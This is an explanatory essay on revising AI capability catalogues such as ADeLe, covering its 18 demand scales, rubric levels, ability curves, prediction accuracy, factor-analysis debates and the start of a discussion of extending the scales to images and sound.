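# Revising an AI capability catalogue: new dimensions, rubric versions and use in regulation

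## How a capability catalogue and its rubrics work

A capability catalogue is a published list of abilities that AI systems may have to different degrees, with a definition and a scale for each. Logical reasoning might be one entry and knowledge of the natural sciences another. Evaluators use the same scales to describe how much of each capability a task requires and how much a system has. With good descriptions, they can explain why a system failed at one task and predict whether it will fail at another.

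Researchers drew up most of these lists for models that read and write text. Systems now also process images and audio, browse the web, run code and work for long stretches on their own, and the lists have no entries for much of that. One example is ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They published a revised version under the same title in Nature in 2026. In the preprint, they acknowledge that the first version of ADeLe covers navigation poorly and has nothing for multimodal systems or robots. They invite other researchers to fill in the rest, which first requires understanding how the existing entries work.

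### Terms

Each entry in a catalogue is a dimension, such as quantitative reasoning (work with numbers and amounts) in ADeLe. A rubric is the set of written instructions for placing a task on a dimension's scale. ADeLe's rubric for quantitative reasoning describes six levels and gives sample tasks for each. The level a task receives is its demand level. In one task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might have a demand level of 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

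Affordances and propensities also affect what a system does, but neither is a capability. An affordance is something the surroundings let a system do. A model with a web browser can look up today's exchange rate, while the same model without one cannot, though its abilities are the same. A propensity is what a system tends to do. A model that can answer "I don't know" but nearly always guesses has a propensity to guess. ADeLe v1.0 has no scale for either. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors, identifies propensities as a particularly promising extension. They may need a different kind of scale, since both extremes of a personality trait are generally bad, whereas a scale for logical ability simply runs from less to more.

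### From 14 abilities to 18 scales

ADeLe's dimensions are older than the language models it measures. In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo, who later co-authored ADeLe, and a co-author published a list of 14 general abilities, drawing on human psychology, research on animal cognition and AI. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan and colleagues, 2021) then used the list to study jobs. It linked 59 generic work tasks to the 14 abilities, and the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with scoring rules. Because the abilities connected tasks to benchmarks, a task could count as exposed to AI even if nobody had built an application for it. The rubrics gave only a yes or no answer to whether a task needed an ability. Researchers still apply the general approach to the workplace, as in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace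 tasks* (2026).

For ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues kept seven of the 14 abilities on the 2019 list, choosing those that made sense for text. Six carried over more or less directly: attention, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, metacognition, mind modelling, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The seventh, navigation, is now part of a broader heading, "spatial reasoning and navigation", whose only rubric is for spatio-physical reasoning. They dropped visual processing and auditory processing, which they give as examples of abilities that don't apply to text. Memory processes, sensorimotor interaction, planning and sequential decision-making, communication, and emotion and self-control are also absent. So someone who wants to extend ADeLe to robots or agents will find several obvious candidates on the 2019 list.

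Some of the remaining dimensions were then split. Comprehension and expression became separate dimensions because some tasks require a lot of reading and hardly any writing. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, became three dimensions, and reasoning became two. This made 11 cognitive dimensions, which the preprint calls "primordial" and the Nature supplement calls "elemental". Five knowledge dimensions were added because general reasoning ability doesn't account for knowledge of a subject such as organic chemistry.

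The remaining new dimensions cover things that make a test item harder or easier without changing what it is supposed to test. Volume captures the added difficulty when an item combines many tasks, such as ten simple additions in an exercise that is marked correct only if all ten are right. Atypicality captures how unlikely it is that the item, or something close to it, has appeared in books or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. Unguessability is the chance of getting an item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options. It has no rubric because a program computes it from the number of choices, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*.

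| Group | Dimension | What a task may require |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a stream of information |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding a text or its equivalent in another form |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words or another form |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts; reasoning from examples and analogies |
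| | Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps with the task from what doesn't |
| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Knowing the limits of one's own knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want and feel |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises |
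| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and amounts |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Grasping how objects relate in space and interact |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering and the like |
| | Customary everyday knowledge | What most adults in a society pick up |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology |
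| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | Coping with an item unlike those in common sources |
| | Volume | Time, on a logarithmic scale, that a competent person needs |
| Computed | Unguessability | Not a demand; the chance of error when guessing |

### What the levels mean

Each of the 18 rubrics has six levels, which run from 0 for no demand at all, through 3 for an intermediate demand, to 5+ for a very high one. Each level has three anchor examples, which are sample tasks that define the level. These examples help people apply the rubric, and they help language models at least as much, because a model rates new items better when it has a few rated ones for reference.

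To make a 3 in logic about as demanding as a 3 in biology, the preprint ties the levels to how rare success is among people. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can do a task of level l, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3. Under the exact criterion, a task is at level l if a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. The preprint takes the highest l that satisfies this, but a bigger group can only make a success more likely, so the lowest must be intended. Level 3 then covers tasks that between about one person in 34 and one in 330 can do, which fits the rule of thumb. For the knowledge dimensions, the levels correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study.

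Education statistics guided the knowledge rubrics, and the authors used their judgement to apply the same spacing to the other scales. Nobody tested the items on groups of 100,000 people. The authors also treat the result as a ratio scale, like length in metres, on which level 4 is twice the demand of level 2. That seems to me the least secure part of the design, because annotators only pick whole numbers from 0 to 5.

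### From a test item to a demand profile

An annotator, human or machine, reads an item alongside one rubric and assigns a level. For ADeLe v1.0 the annotator was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Its prompt contained the rubric, the item and an instruction to reason step by step before ending with a whole number. Repeating this for all 18 rubrics gives the item's demand profile. GPT-4o produced 289,944 annotations in total. The human annotators in the study needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 items on a single rubric, so the same work would have taken people roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. GPT-4o's levels agreed well with those of a five-person panel on a sample of 900.

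The annotated items make up the battery, the test on which evaluators run each system. To assemble it, Zhou and colleagues searched the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences for papers with "bench" in the title and added a few sources from elsewhere. They kept benchmarks with objectively correct answers that a program could grade, and on which the best models of the time scored below 75%. Taking up to 500 items per task gave 21,996. They then threw out items with doubtful answer keys or ambiguous wording, items without a usable annotation, and items on which two grading models disagreed. That left 16,108 items from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks. (The website's table adds up to 16,308 because it overstates one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by 200.)

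The selection rules limit what the battery can measure because they exclude tasks that need long answers or have several valid answers. Most of the benchmarks also require no mind modelling or spatial reasoning.

### From answers to an ability

To profile a model, an evaluator runs it on the battery and marks each answer right or wrong. The evaluator then draws a success curve for each dimension, which plots the share of correct answers against the demand level.

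Nearly every item places demands on several dimensions at once. If a model fails a question that needs a little skill at picking out relevant information and a great deal of medical knowledge, the failure is poor evidence about its ability to pick out information. Covering every combination of levels would take 6^19 items, about 600 trillion. The proposed workaround is the "dominant slice", which counts an item at level l of a dimension only if the item has level l on that dimension and no other demand exceeds l.

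Three questions, all at level 2 for identifying relevant information, illustrate the rule. A question about population counts because none of its demands is above level 2. The rule excludes another question, which reaches level 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, and one about a 58-year-old man, which reaches level 5 for applied sciences.

Ties are allowed, which somewhat weakens the separation between dimensions. An item at level 4 for both logic and formal sciences counts toward both curves, so a model that lacks the mathematics will look worse at logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the Nature supplement that the estimates depend on how the dimensions correlate within the battery.

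With the items sorted, the evaluator fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates at levels 1 to 5:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − a)))

Here p is the chance of success at demand level x, k is the steepness of the drop, and a is the level at which success is 50%. That level is the system's ability, so a system with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level-4 items right. Strictly, ability is the area under the curve from zero upwards, ln(1 + e^(ka))/k. This is almost equal to a for a curve that starts near 100% and, unlike a, cannot turn negative for a very weak model. The 18 abilities together form the ability profile.

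For example, roughly 3,785 items on natural-science knowledge pass the dominance rule. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B gets 62% of them right, and its ability is 4.3. If hundreds of copies of the 699 level-5 items were added to the test, its average accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

The estimate is less reliable at high ability levels. The battery has few very hard items, and the strongest models tested still solved a good share of them, so their 50% point can lie beyond the last data point. The fitting procedure adds an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight. An ability of 6 or 7 is thus extrapolated, and the stronger the model, the more its profile depends on extrapolation.

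### Putting the two profiles together

A small example in the preprint has four unnamed dimensions, called comprehension, logic, chemistry and spatial reasoning here. A system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system meets every demand except logic, where the task requires 4 and the system has 2. The prediction is that the system will fail, and the shortfall in logic explains why. A system with more logical ability might succeed, and so might this one if the task required less logic.

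The example assumes that spare ability in chemistry cannot make up for missing logic, but how far that holds is an empirical question. The Nature supplement tests a simple formula that uses a standard logistic curve to turn each gap between ability and demand into a probability, then averages the probabilities. In the example, these are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The lowest fits the prediction of failure, but the geometric mean is 0.52, about an even chance of success. On the real battery, an average that penalises low values slightly less than the geometric mean separated successes from failures best among the three settings Zhou and colleagues report. The worst shortfall in a profile is therefore useful for explaining a failure but only a rough guide to predicting one.

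For their main forecasts, the authors trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 18 demand levels plus unguessability as inputs. Each predictor was a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees). They scored each predictor by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

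| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Item text, with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Item text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The top row gives the Nature figures, which differ from the preprint's by at most 0.001. The other rows come from the preprint. The preprint's full results give 0.811 for new tasks and 0.747 for new benchmarks, but two captions in the Nature supplement swap these figures, apparently by mistake. All figures are averages over 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

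On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels are no better than those of a fine-tuned language model, though they take far less compute and are easier to interpret. They do better on material the predictor has not seen, but this advantage shrinks for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think such declines come mainly from a lack of varied data, because the 63 tasks contain few examples of many combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a 2026 article for a general audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, 0.881, mislabelled as accuracy on new ones. AUROC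 is not the percentage of correct predictions, and GPT-4o's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.826.

In the profiles, knowledge abilities rose mainly with model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logic, quantity, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 items support the finding on other minds. All 15 models are now old. The newest are o1 and a set of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from around the start of 2025, and the oldest are base models that often repeated the question instead of answering it. The results are evidence that the method can work, but weak evidence about the abilities of current systems.

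### Benchmarks, factors and catalogues

Benchmark scores reported by topic can mislead, because a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what its items require. One civil service exam in the battery is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on almost every other dimension. Differences in difficulty cause as much confusion. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could cite either score to settle whether the model can reason. The demand profiles in the Nature supplement show that the easy half is mostly at level 3 for reasoning, while the hard half is shifted towards level 4, about where this model's success curve drops fastest.

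Another alternative is to derive the dimensions from test scores. Factor analysis takes the scores of many models on many tests and looks for a few hidden factors that would explain the correlations. It needs no rubrics, but its results depend on which models are in the sample. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2023 study of language models that found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and a study the following year that found a single general factor. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, has a related limitation. In its usual form, it estimates a question's difficulty from the results of those who answered it, so it has no estimate for a new question. A rubric can assign a level to a new question before any system has tried it, and an ability score computed from the resulting curve does not change when other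 models are added to the comparison.

A catalogue's dimensions rest on its authors' judgement. In ADeLe's battery, the dimension "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" has correlations above 0.8 with two others, and a factor analysis might well have merged them. The authors keep them separate because an item could in principle be high on one and low on another, even if few items in current benchmarks are. They also have to judge which dimensions are missing, because a catalogue gains a dimension only when somebody decides to add one, whereas the results of a factor analysis will change as new models are included.

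## Deciding whether a new behaviour needs a new entry

When AI systems start to do something new, or to fail in a new way, a gap in the catalogue is only one possible reason. It is also the most expensive one to act on. Someone has to write a rubric for a new dimension and annotate the whole battery with it, whereas a new kind of task may only call for some extra test items. It therefore makes sense to rule out the cheaper explanations first, roughly in this order:

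| What may be new | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Annotate it with the existing rubrics and compare predicted with actual success | Add items |
| The level of demand | See whether the failures cluster at the top level of a dimension | Add levels |
| The input format | Present the same content in the old and the new format | Add items in the new format; if a gap remains, split a dimension or add one for perception |
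| An affordance | Run the same model with and without the tool | Keep a separate record of tools |
| A propensity | Change the instructions or incentives | Keep a separate record of tendencies |
| A capability | Look for failures that the other checks leave unexplained | Split a dimension or add one |

Many new behaviours will fall under the first row. For example, ADeLe already covers a benchmark of tax returns if the tasks require only reading, arithmetic and some knowledge of law. If the predictor gives a model a 60% chance of success on these tasks and the model gets 58% right, the tasks go into the battery without a new entry.

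ADeLe's top level, 5+, covers everything from level 5 upwards, so a level-5 task and a level-8 task get the same annotation. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding levels 6 and above as one way to make models more predictable. If a model's unexpected failures are nearly all on items at 5+ for logic, the logic scale needs more levels.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) shows how input format can affect a score. It adapts three tests from neuropsychology for ten models that accept both text and images. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes it has enough information to rule out. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it received the boxes only as an image, and 0.989 when text accompanied the image, although the text added nothing about the state of the game. GPT-5 could evidently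 do the search, so these results are no reason to add a dimension for searching, though they may be a reason to add one for vision.

The same test shows what an affordance does, in this case for people. Eleven volunteers averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see the full history of their moves, and nobody's memory had improved in between. A model with a notes file is in a similar position, and the notes file belongs in a record beside the ability profile. (Whether agents need dimensions of their own even after evaluators have recorded their tools is a separate question.)

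Propensities can be hard to tell apart from capabilities. A model that gives up after a wrong first attempt may be unable to do better, or it may just tend to stop there. If it corrects itself when told to check its work, a tendency is the more likely explanation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities as something to measure in their own right, and uses ADeLe's rubrics to describe what each prompt demands. But changing the instructions doesn't always settle the question. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models hints and let them take notes, which produced only partial gains. They concluded that the underlying problem was ability.

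That leaves capabilities. Before adding one, a reviser should reread the existing definitions. ADeLe's "critical thinking processes" covers monitoring and regulating several lines of thought, which could include noticing one's own mistakes. If a definition already covers the behaviour but the levels don't pick it up, the better remedy is to revise that rubric. (Companies that track dangerous capabilities have a different reason for adding an entry, namely the harm the capability could do.)

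### Failures that the profile does not explain

If a catalogue lacks an important dimension, some sets of tasks will be rated equally demanding even though a system succeeds much less often on one than on another. An evaluator can look for such cases by comparing success rates on tasks whose demand profiles match as closely as the battery allows.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 office tasks with matching demand profiles, and the predictor gives an AI agent a 70% chance of success on each. The agent can work straight through 100 of them. On the other 100, its first attempt nearly always contains an error that it has to notice and recover from. The agent succeeds at 72 of the straightforward tasks and 31 of the recovery tasks.

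If the true rate is 70%, the standard error for 100 tasks is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The 72% is well within the range of chance. The 31% is 39 points too low, which is about 8.5 standard errors, and chance would practically never produce that. The result doesn't depend on the predictor being well calibrated, either. The two groups differ from each other by 41 points, with a standard error of about 6.4 points.

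The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that the recovery tasks are ten problems in ten versions each, and that the agent solves either all the versions of a problem or none. Then there are effectively ten tasks, the standard error is 14.5 points, and the shortfall is only 2.7 standard errors. An evaluator who tried a hundred ways of grouping the tasks would expect to find a shortfall that large about once by chance.

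Rounding is another possible explanation. Annotators give whole numbers, so two groups at "level 3" could differ by almost a full level. On a success curve with steepness k = 1, a drop from 70% to 31% corresponds to 1.6 levels, which is too large for rounding alone to explain. On a curve with k = 2, the same drop is only 0.8 levels, and the recovery tasks may be at the harder end of an existing level. Asking annotators to rank the two groups against each other on the most important dimensions would help to check this.

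There are also many mundane causes. Zhou and colleagues list guessing, memorised answers, sensitivity to wording, randomness in the models, and mistakes by graders and annotators. Randomness can have a large effect. On the easy image version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Because the task was the same each time, a new task dimension could not explain the spread, and the remedy is to repeat the runs. Annotation errors look less worrying, at least for GPT-4o. Its disagreements with the human panel about demand levels had almost no correlation with its failures on the same questions (−0.06 on average over the 18 dimensions), though the sample was small and the correlations for single dimensions ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

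Unexpected successes deserve the same scrutiny as unexpected failures. GPT-4o correctly answered some questions that both it and the human panel had rated level 5, including one about osteopathic treatment for a patient whose cancer had spread to the bone. Zhou and colleagues think either both ratings were wrong or something outside their dimensions was involved. But a model with an ability of 4 should still get some level-5 items right, so single successes are weak evidence of a missing dimension. A group of tasks on which a model does far better than predicted would be stronger evidence.

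The invented example also has a conceptual problem. A demand level is supposed to describe the task, but whether a task requires recovery depends partly on who is doing it, because an agent that makes no errors has nothing to recover from. One solution is to start every agent halfway through work that already contains a mistake, although someone else's mistake may be easier to spot than one's own.

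### Does the candidate improve predictions?

The evaluator can't confirm a dimension on the same 200 tasks that suggested it. Instead, the evaluator drafts a rubric, annotates the battery with it, and trains two predictors, one with the candidate dimension and one without. The evaluator then compares the predictors on whole benchmarks that weren't used to train them or to draft the rubric.

In the example, the existing profile gives all 200 tasks the same chance of success, so the old predictor can't rank them and its AUROC is 0.5. Knowing only whether a task requires recovery raises the AUROC to 0.71. The gain on new benchmarks would probably be smaller, since the evaluator noticed these tasks because the gap was large.

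An average over the whole battery would hide most of the improvement, because a hundred recovery tasks added to ADeLe's 16,108 items would make up 0.6% of the total. It is better to compare the predictors on held-out tasks that place some demand on the candidate dimension, and to check separately that predictions on other tasks haven't become worse.

The comparison should also include models from several developers, because what remains in the scores after removing the main trend can reflect one company's training priorities. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to benchmark scores. One general component captured about half the variance. The next, which was only borderline significant, favoured models that were good at agentic tasks and poor at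 vision and mathematics, and its five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. If only one developer's models struggle with recovery, that is useful to know about those models, but it is a weaker reason to add a permanent entry.

### How many dimensions are enough

The same kind of comparison can be run in reverse, by removing dimensions and seeing how much worse the predictions get. The Nature supplement has several such ablations, along with results for rival ways of describing tasks. The figures are AUROC averages over the 15 models, with the two swapped captions put right:

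| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The same without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 11 broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six selected dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
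| Bloom's taxonomy and general difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy and general difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| General difficulty alone | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

The 11 broad dimensions consist of seven cognitive headings, one heading for all knowledge, and the three measures of atypicality, volume and unguessability, so they differ from the 11 cognitive dimensions in ADeLe v1.0. Where a heading combines several dimensions, it takes the highest level among them. This reduces performance by 0.013 on familiar tasks and by almost nothing on new benchmarks.

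The six selected dimensions are calibrating knowns and unknowns, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and unguessability. They lose only 0.005 on new benchmarks, but this comparison is slightly biased in their favour because Zhou and colleagues picked the six by their importance in predictors trained on all the benchmarks, including those later held out.

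For o1, using fewer dimensions improved predictions on new benchmarks. AUROC rose from 0.710 with the full set to 0.725 with the broad dimensions and 0.737 with the six. Zhou and colleagues also added dimensions one at a time, starting with the most important, and found little improvement on unfamiliar material beyond about eight. They suspect that the predictor overfits, learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over.

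There seems to be a strong case for a shorter catalogue, but choosing which dimensions to keep is difficult because their importance differs between model families. Logical reasoning is the second most important input for predicting the Llama models, but it isn't in the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge of natural sciences is fourth for the DeepSeek group but outside the top ten for both Llama and OpenAI. These rankings are somewhat unstable, because when two dimensions are correlated, a predictor can rely on either one, which makes the other look unimportant. Still, trimming the catalogue to suit Llama might remove dimensions that matter for the next family.

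The rival taxonomies do much worse. Bloom's taxonomy, from education, classifies questions by teaching goal, from recalling knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's taxonomy sorts uses of generative AI into six categories, such as summarising and retrieving information. Neither was meant to measure how hard a question is, so beating them is a weak test. Asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 beats both. The results are good evidence for using graded demands rather than categories of task, but they don't show whether ADeLe's 18 scales are better than 18 other graded scales, which is what a reviser would most like to know. The poor scores of Bloom's and Miller and Tang's taxonomies suggest that the initial choice of taxonomy matters at least somewhat, although the ADeLe team's technical blog calls it "not that relevant", provided that researchers build predictive models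 and select dimensions from there.

### Do finer dimensions explain more?

One ADeLe co-author concedes that the 11 broad dimensions predict about as well as the finer ones, but would keep the finer ones because they give more detailed explanations. This is plausible for knowledge, since many questions require chemistry but no history, and it is more useful to learn that a model is weak in chemistry than that it is weak in knowledge.

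The case for separate entries is less obvious when tasks usually require the abilities together. To show that a model failed because it couldn't identify the relevant information, rather than because it couldn't monitor its own reasoning, evaluators need tasks that require much of one ability and little of the other. Without such tasks, a profile that lists the two abilities separately looks more informative than it is.

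*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* shows how this can go wrong. Prunty and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ADeLe, began with 18 capabilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash annotate about 19,500 items. The two annotators' ratings were almost unrelated for prospective memory and for "attention and inhibitory control" (correlations of 0.09 or lower), so the researchers dropped both capabilities. Ratings for the remaining 16 often rose and fell together across items, which left the statistical model little basis for telling the abilities apart. The researchers therefore merged the 16 into eight.

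The paper says the merged capabilities may still be distinct in principle, and that the battery just didn't separate them. Merging them causes a problem when the paper turns to jobs, because every capability in a merged group receives the same estimated level, even for a job that needs one of them far more than the others. The paper also averages the demands within a group, so an item at level 5 for one capability and level 1 for another comes out at 3. ADeLe's broad dimensions, which take the maximum, would keep it at 5. Averaging may partly explain why no item in the merged battery reaches level 5, though the paper attributes this to the choice of benchmarks.

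Two dimensions need not be merged just because they are correlated. In an ordinary regression with two predictors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.5, roughly the cutoff Prunty and colleagues used, the factor is 1.3. At 0.8 it is 2.8, so an evaluator needs nearly three times as many items for the same precision, which a battery of 16,000 can often supply. At 0.95 it is about 10. The inflation is greater when many dimensions overlap, but 0.5 still seems a cautious cutoff.

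A direct test of the co-author's reply would use pairs of items that differ in one fine-grained demand and match on the rest. If a model's success changes as its profile predicts, the finer dimension helps explain its performance; otherwise the dimension is mostly a label. Until then, it seems reasonable to annotate the fine dimensions, since that takes little work, but to report separate abilities only where the test battery can distinguish them.

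### One factor or three

A more radical objection, based on factor analysis, is that models may have only one or a few underlying abilities, in which case a list of 18 describes differences that hardly exist.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) extracted the three factors mentioned earlier from the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Together, the factors explained 82% of the variance. The sample was small and the model fitted poorly (a comparative fit index of 0.70, where analysts usually want at least 0.9), although a Bayesian analysis gave a similar picture. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

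Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor. The revised version of their paper covers 591 models and 12 tests, and the results were similar across three methods of removing near-duplicate models. They also found a smaller factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing, although the ADeLe team says they found "one general factor only". More recently, Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

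The general factor is real, because models good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others, but it may not be an ability. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on reading and arithmetic, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, not because reading and arithmetic are the same skill. Model size may have the same effect as age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. A statistical model that treats size separately fitted the leaderboard data better than ordinary factor analysis, and its capability estimates predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than those of a method based on scaling laws. Epoch AI likewise warns that training compute and release date affect the correlations between benchmarks. In its data, benchmarks from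 different categories correlated more strongly (0.79) than benchmarks from the same category (0.68), so the categories seem to explain little about how models differ.

The ADeLe team's best reply is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the sampled models differ. If all of them are equally bad at recovering from errors, no factor for recovery will appear. The comparison of task groups described above would still reveal this weakness, because it works for a single model.

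A general factor can coexist with the "jagged" profiles of current models, which do hard things well and some easy things badly, and Haznitrama and colleagues report both. The team also replies that such profiles would be inconsistent with one to three underlying abilities, but this reply is weaker because factor analysis looks at how models differ from each other on each test. If every model does badly on the same "easy" test, the test's average falls but the factors don't change. A general factor describes how a particular set of models varies, so it is no reason to delete catalogue entries, which describe what tasks require.

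### Capabilities that people don't have

ADeLe's approach assumes that a set of universal cognitive capabilities exists, that the current literature covers them well, and that superhuman systems won't turn out to have very alien ones. One of its co-authors has stated this assumption openly.

The literature probably doesn't yet determine what belongs in a catalogue, since researchers with much in common have drawn very different lists from it. In the ADeLe preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that human constructs such as working memory and processing speed aren't very informative about AI systems. The workplace study, which shares some authors with the preprint, includes a family of memory capabilities, among them working memory.

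There is also some evidence that familiar capabilities separate differently in machines than in people. In the box test, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened, and were close to perfect once they could see the history. The models always had the history, yet several scored near zero on the hard image version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have. But the best models did well when the same game was presented as text, so I think trouble reading the images is at least as likely an explanation. Under either explanation, a single score for "working memory" would mean something different for a person and for a model. With 11 people and ten models, this evidence is only suggestive, but it points towards splitting a familiar dimension rather than adding an alien one.

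A capability alien to humans would be harder to handle. ADeLe ties level l to a group of 10^l people, and there are only about 8 billion people (10^9.9), so levels above about 10 don't correspond to any human group. If no human could do even the simplest task that required a capability, its rubric couldn't use human performance to define its lowest level.

It may also be unclear whether a capability is new. Suppose that a system reads a million documents at once and notices that two of them contradict each other. An annotator could call this an extreme level on the existing attention and volume dimensions, or a new capability that has no name yet. The test is whether the existing dimensions predict when the system succeeds. If it does far better than predicted on a whole group of such tasks, and checks have ruled out memorised answers and faulty ratings, the catalogue is missing something.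 This test can't detect a capability that nobody thinks to include tasks for, and ADeLe's battery contains only questions whose answers people already know how to check.

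## Extending the catalogue to images, sound and physical action

Anyone extending a text catalogue to images, sound and physical action first has to decide whether to treat a modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video) as a format or as a source of new capabilities. This choice determines which capabilities a wrong answer counts against. If modality is a format, reading a chart and reading a table are the same capability applied to different material. The alternative is to add dimensions for new capabilities such as seeing or gripping.

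A geometry problem might read, "Triangle ABC has sides AB = 13, AC = 13 and BC = 10, and D is the midpoint of BC. How long is AD?" (The answer is 12.) An annotator might rate this level 3 for knowledge of formal sciences and level 2 for quantitative and spatio-physical reasoning. In a second version, the triangle is a drawing with the lengths marked, and the only text is "How long is AD?"

If the catalogue treats images as a format, the drawing gets much the same profile plus a label. A model that misreads a 13 as an 18 will fail, and the failure will lower its estimated knowledge of formal sciences, the highest demand in the profile. If the catalogue treats vision as a capability, the drawing also gets a level for visual perception, perhaps 1, which a predictor can use. But ADeLe counts an item towards a dimension whenever no other demand is higher, so the misreading still lowers the formal-sciences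 score. The item would be excluded from the formal-sciences curve only if the drawing were hard enough to read to rate 4 or 5 for perception. Adding a dimension therefore doesn't stop poor vision from lowering the knowledge and reasoning scores. To prevent that, evaluators need a separate success curve for each format.

ADeLe's rubrics are already closer to the first option, although its battery contains only text. Zhou and colleagues define verbal comprehension as covering "different formats or modalities", and their anchor examples for attention include spotting glasses in a photo, following a clarinet through a symphony and finding suitcases in an airport video feed. This works as long as the material is easy to perceive. Recognising a familiar face in a photograph is an anchor for level 0 of critical thinking, and it would rate low on most other dimensions too. Blurring the photograph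 makes the task much harder but hardly changes those levels, which is a good argument for adding a perception dimension.

### Telling poor perception from poor reasoning

The main risk is that a low "reasoning" score reflects poor perception instead. Paired items, which present the same problem in two formats, can reveal this, but a gap in scores between the formats can also have other causes.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, turned text problems into images of black type on a white background. They added a third condition, in which the model transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcription. This splits the loss of accuracy in two:

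text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

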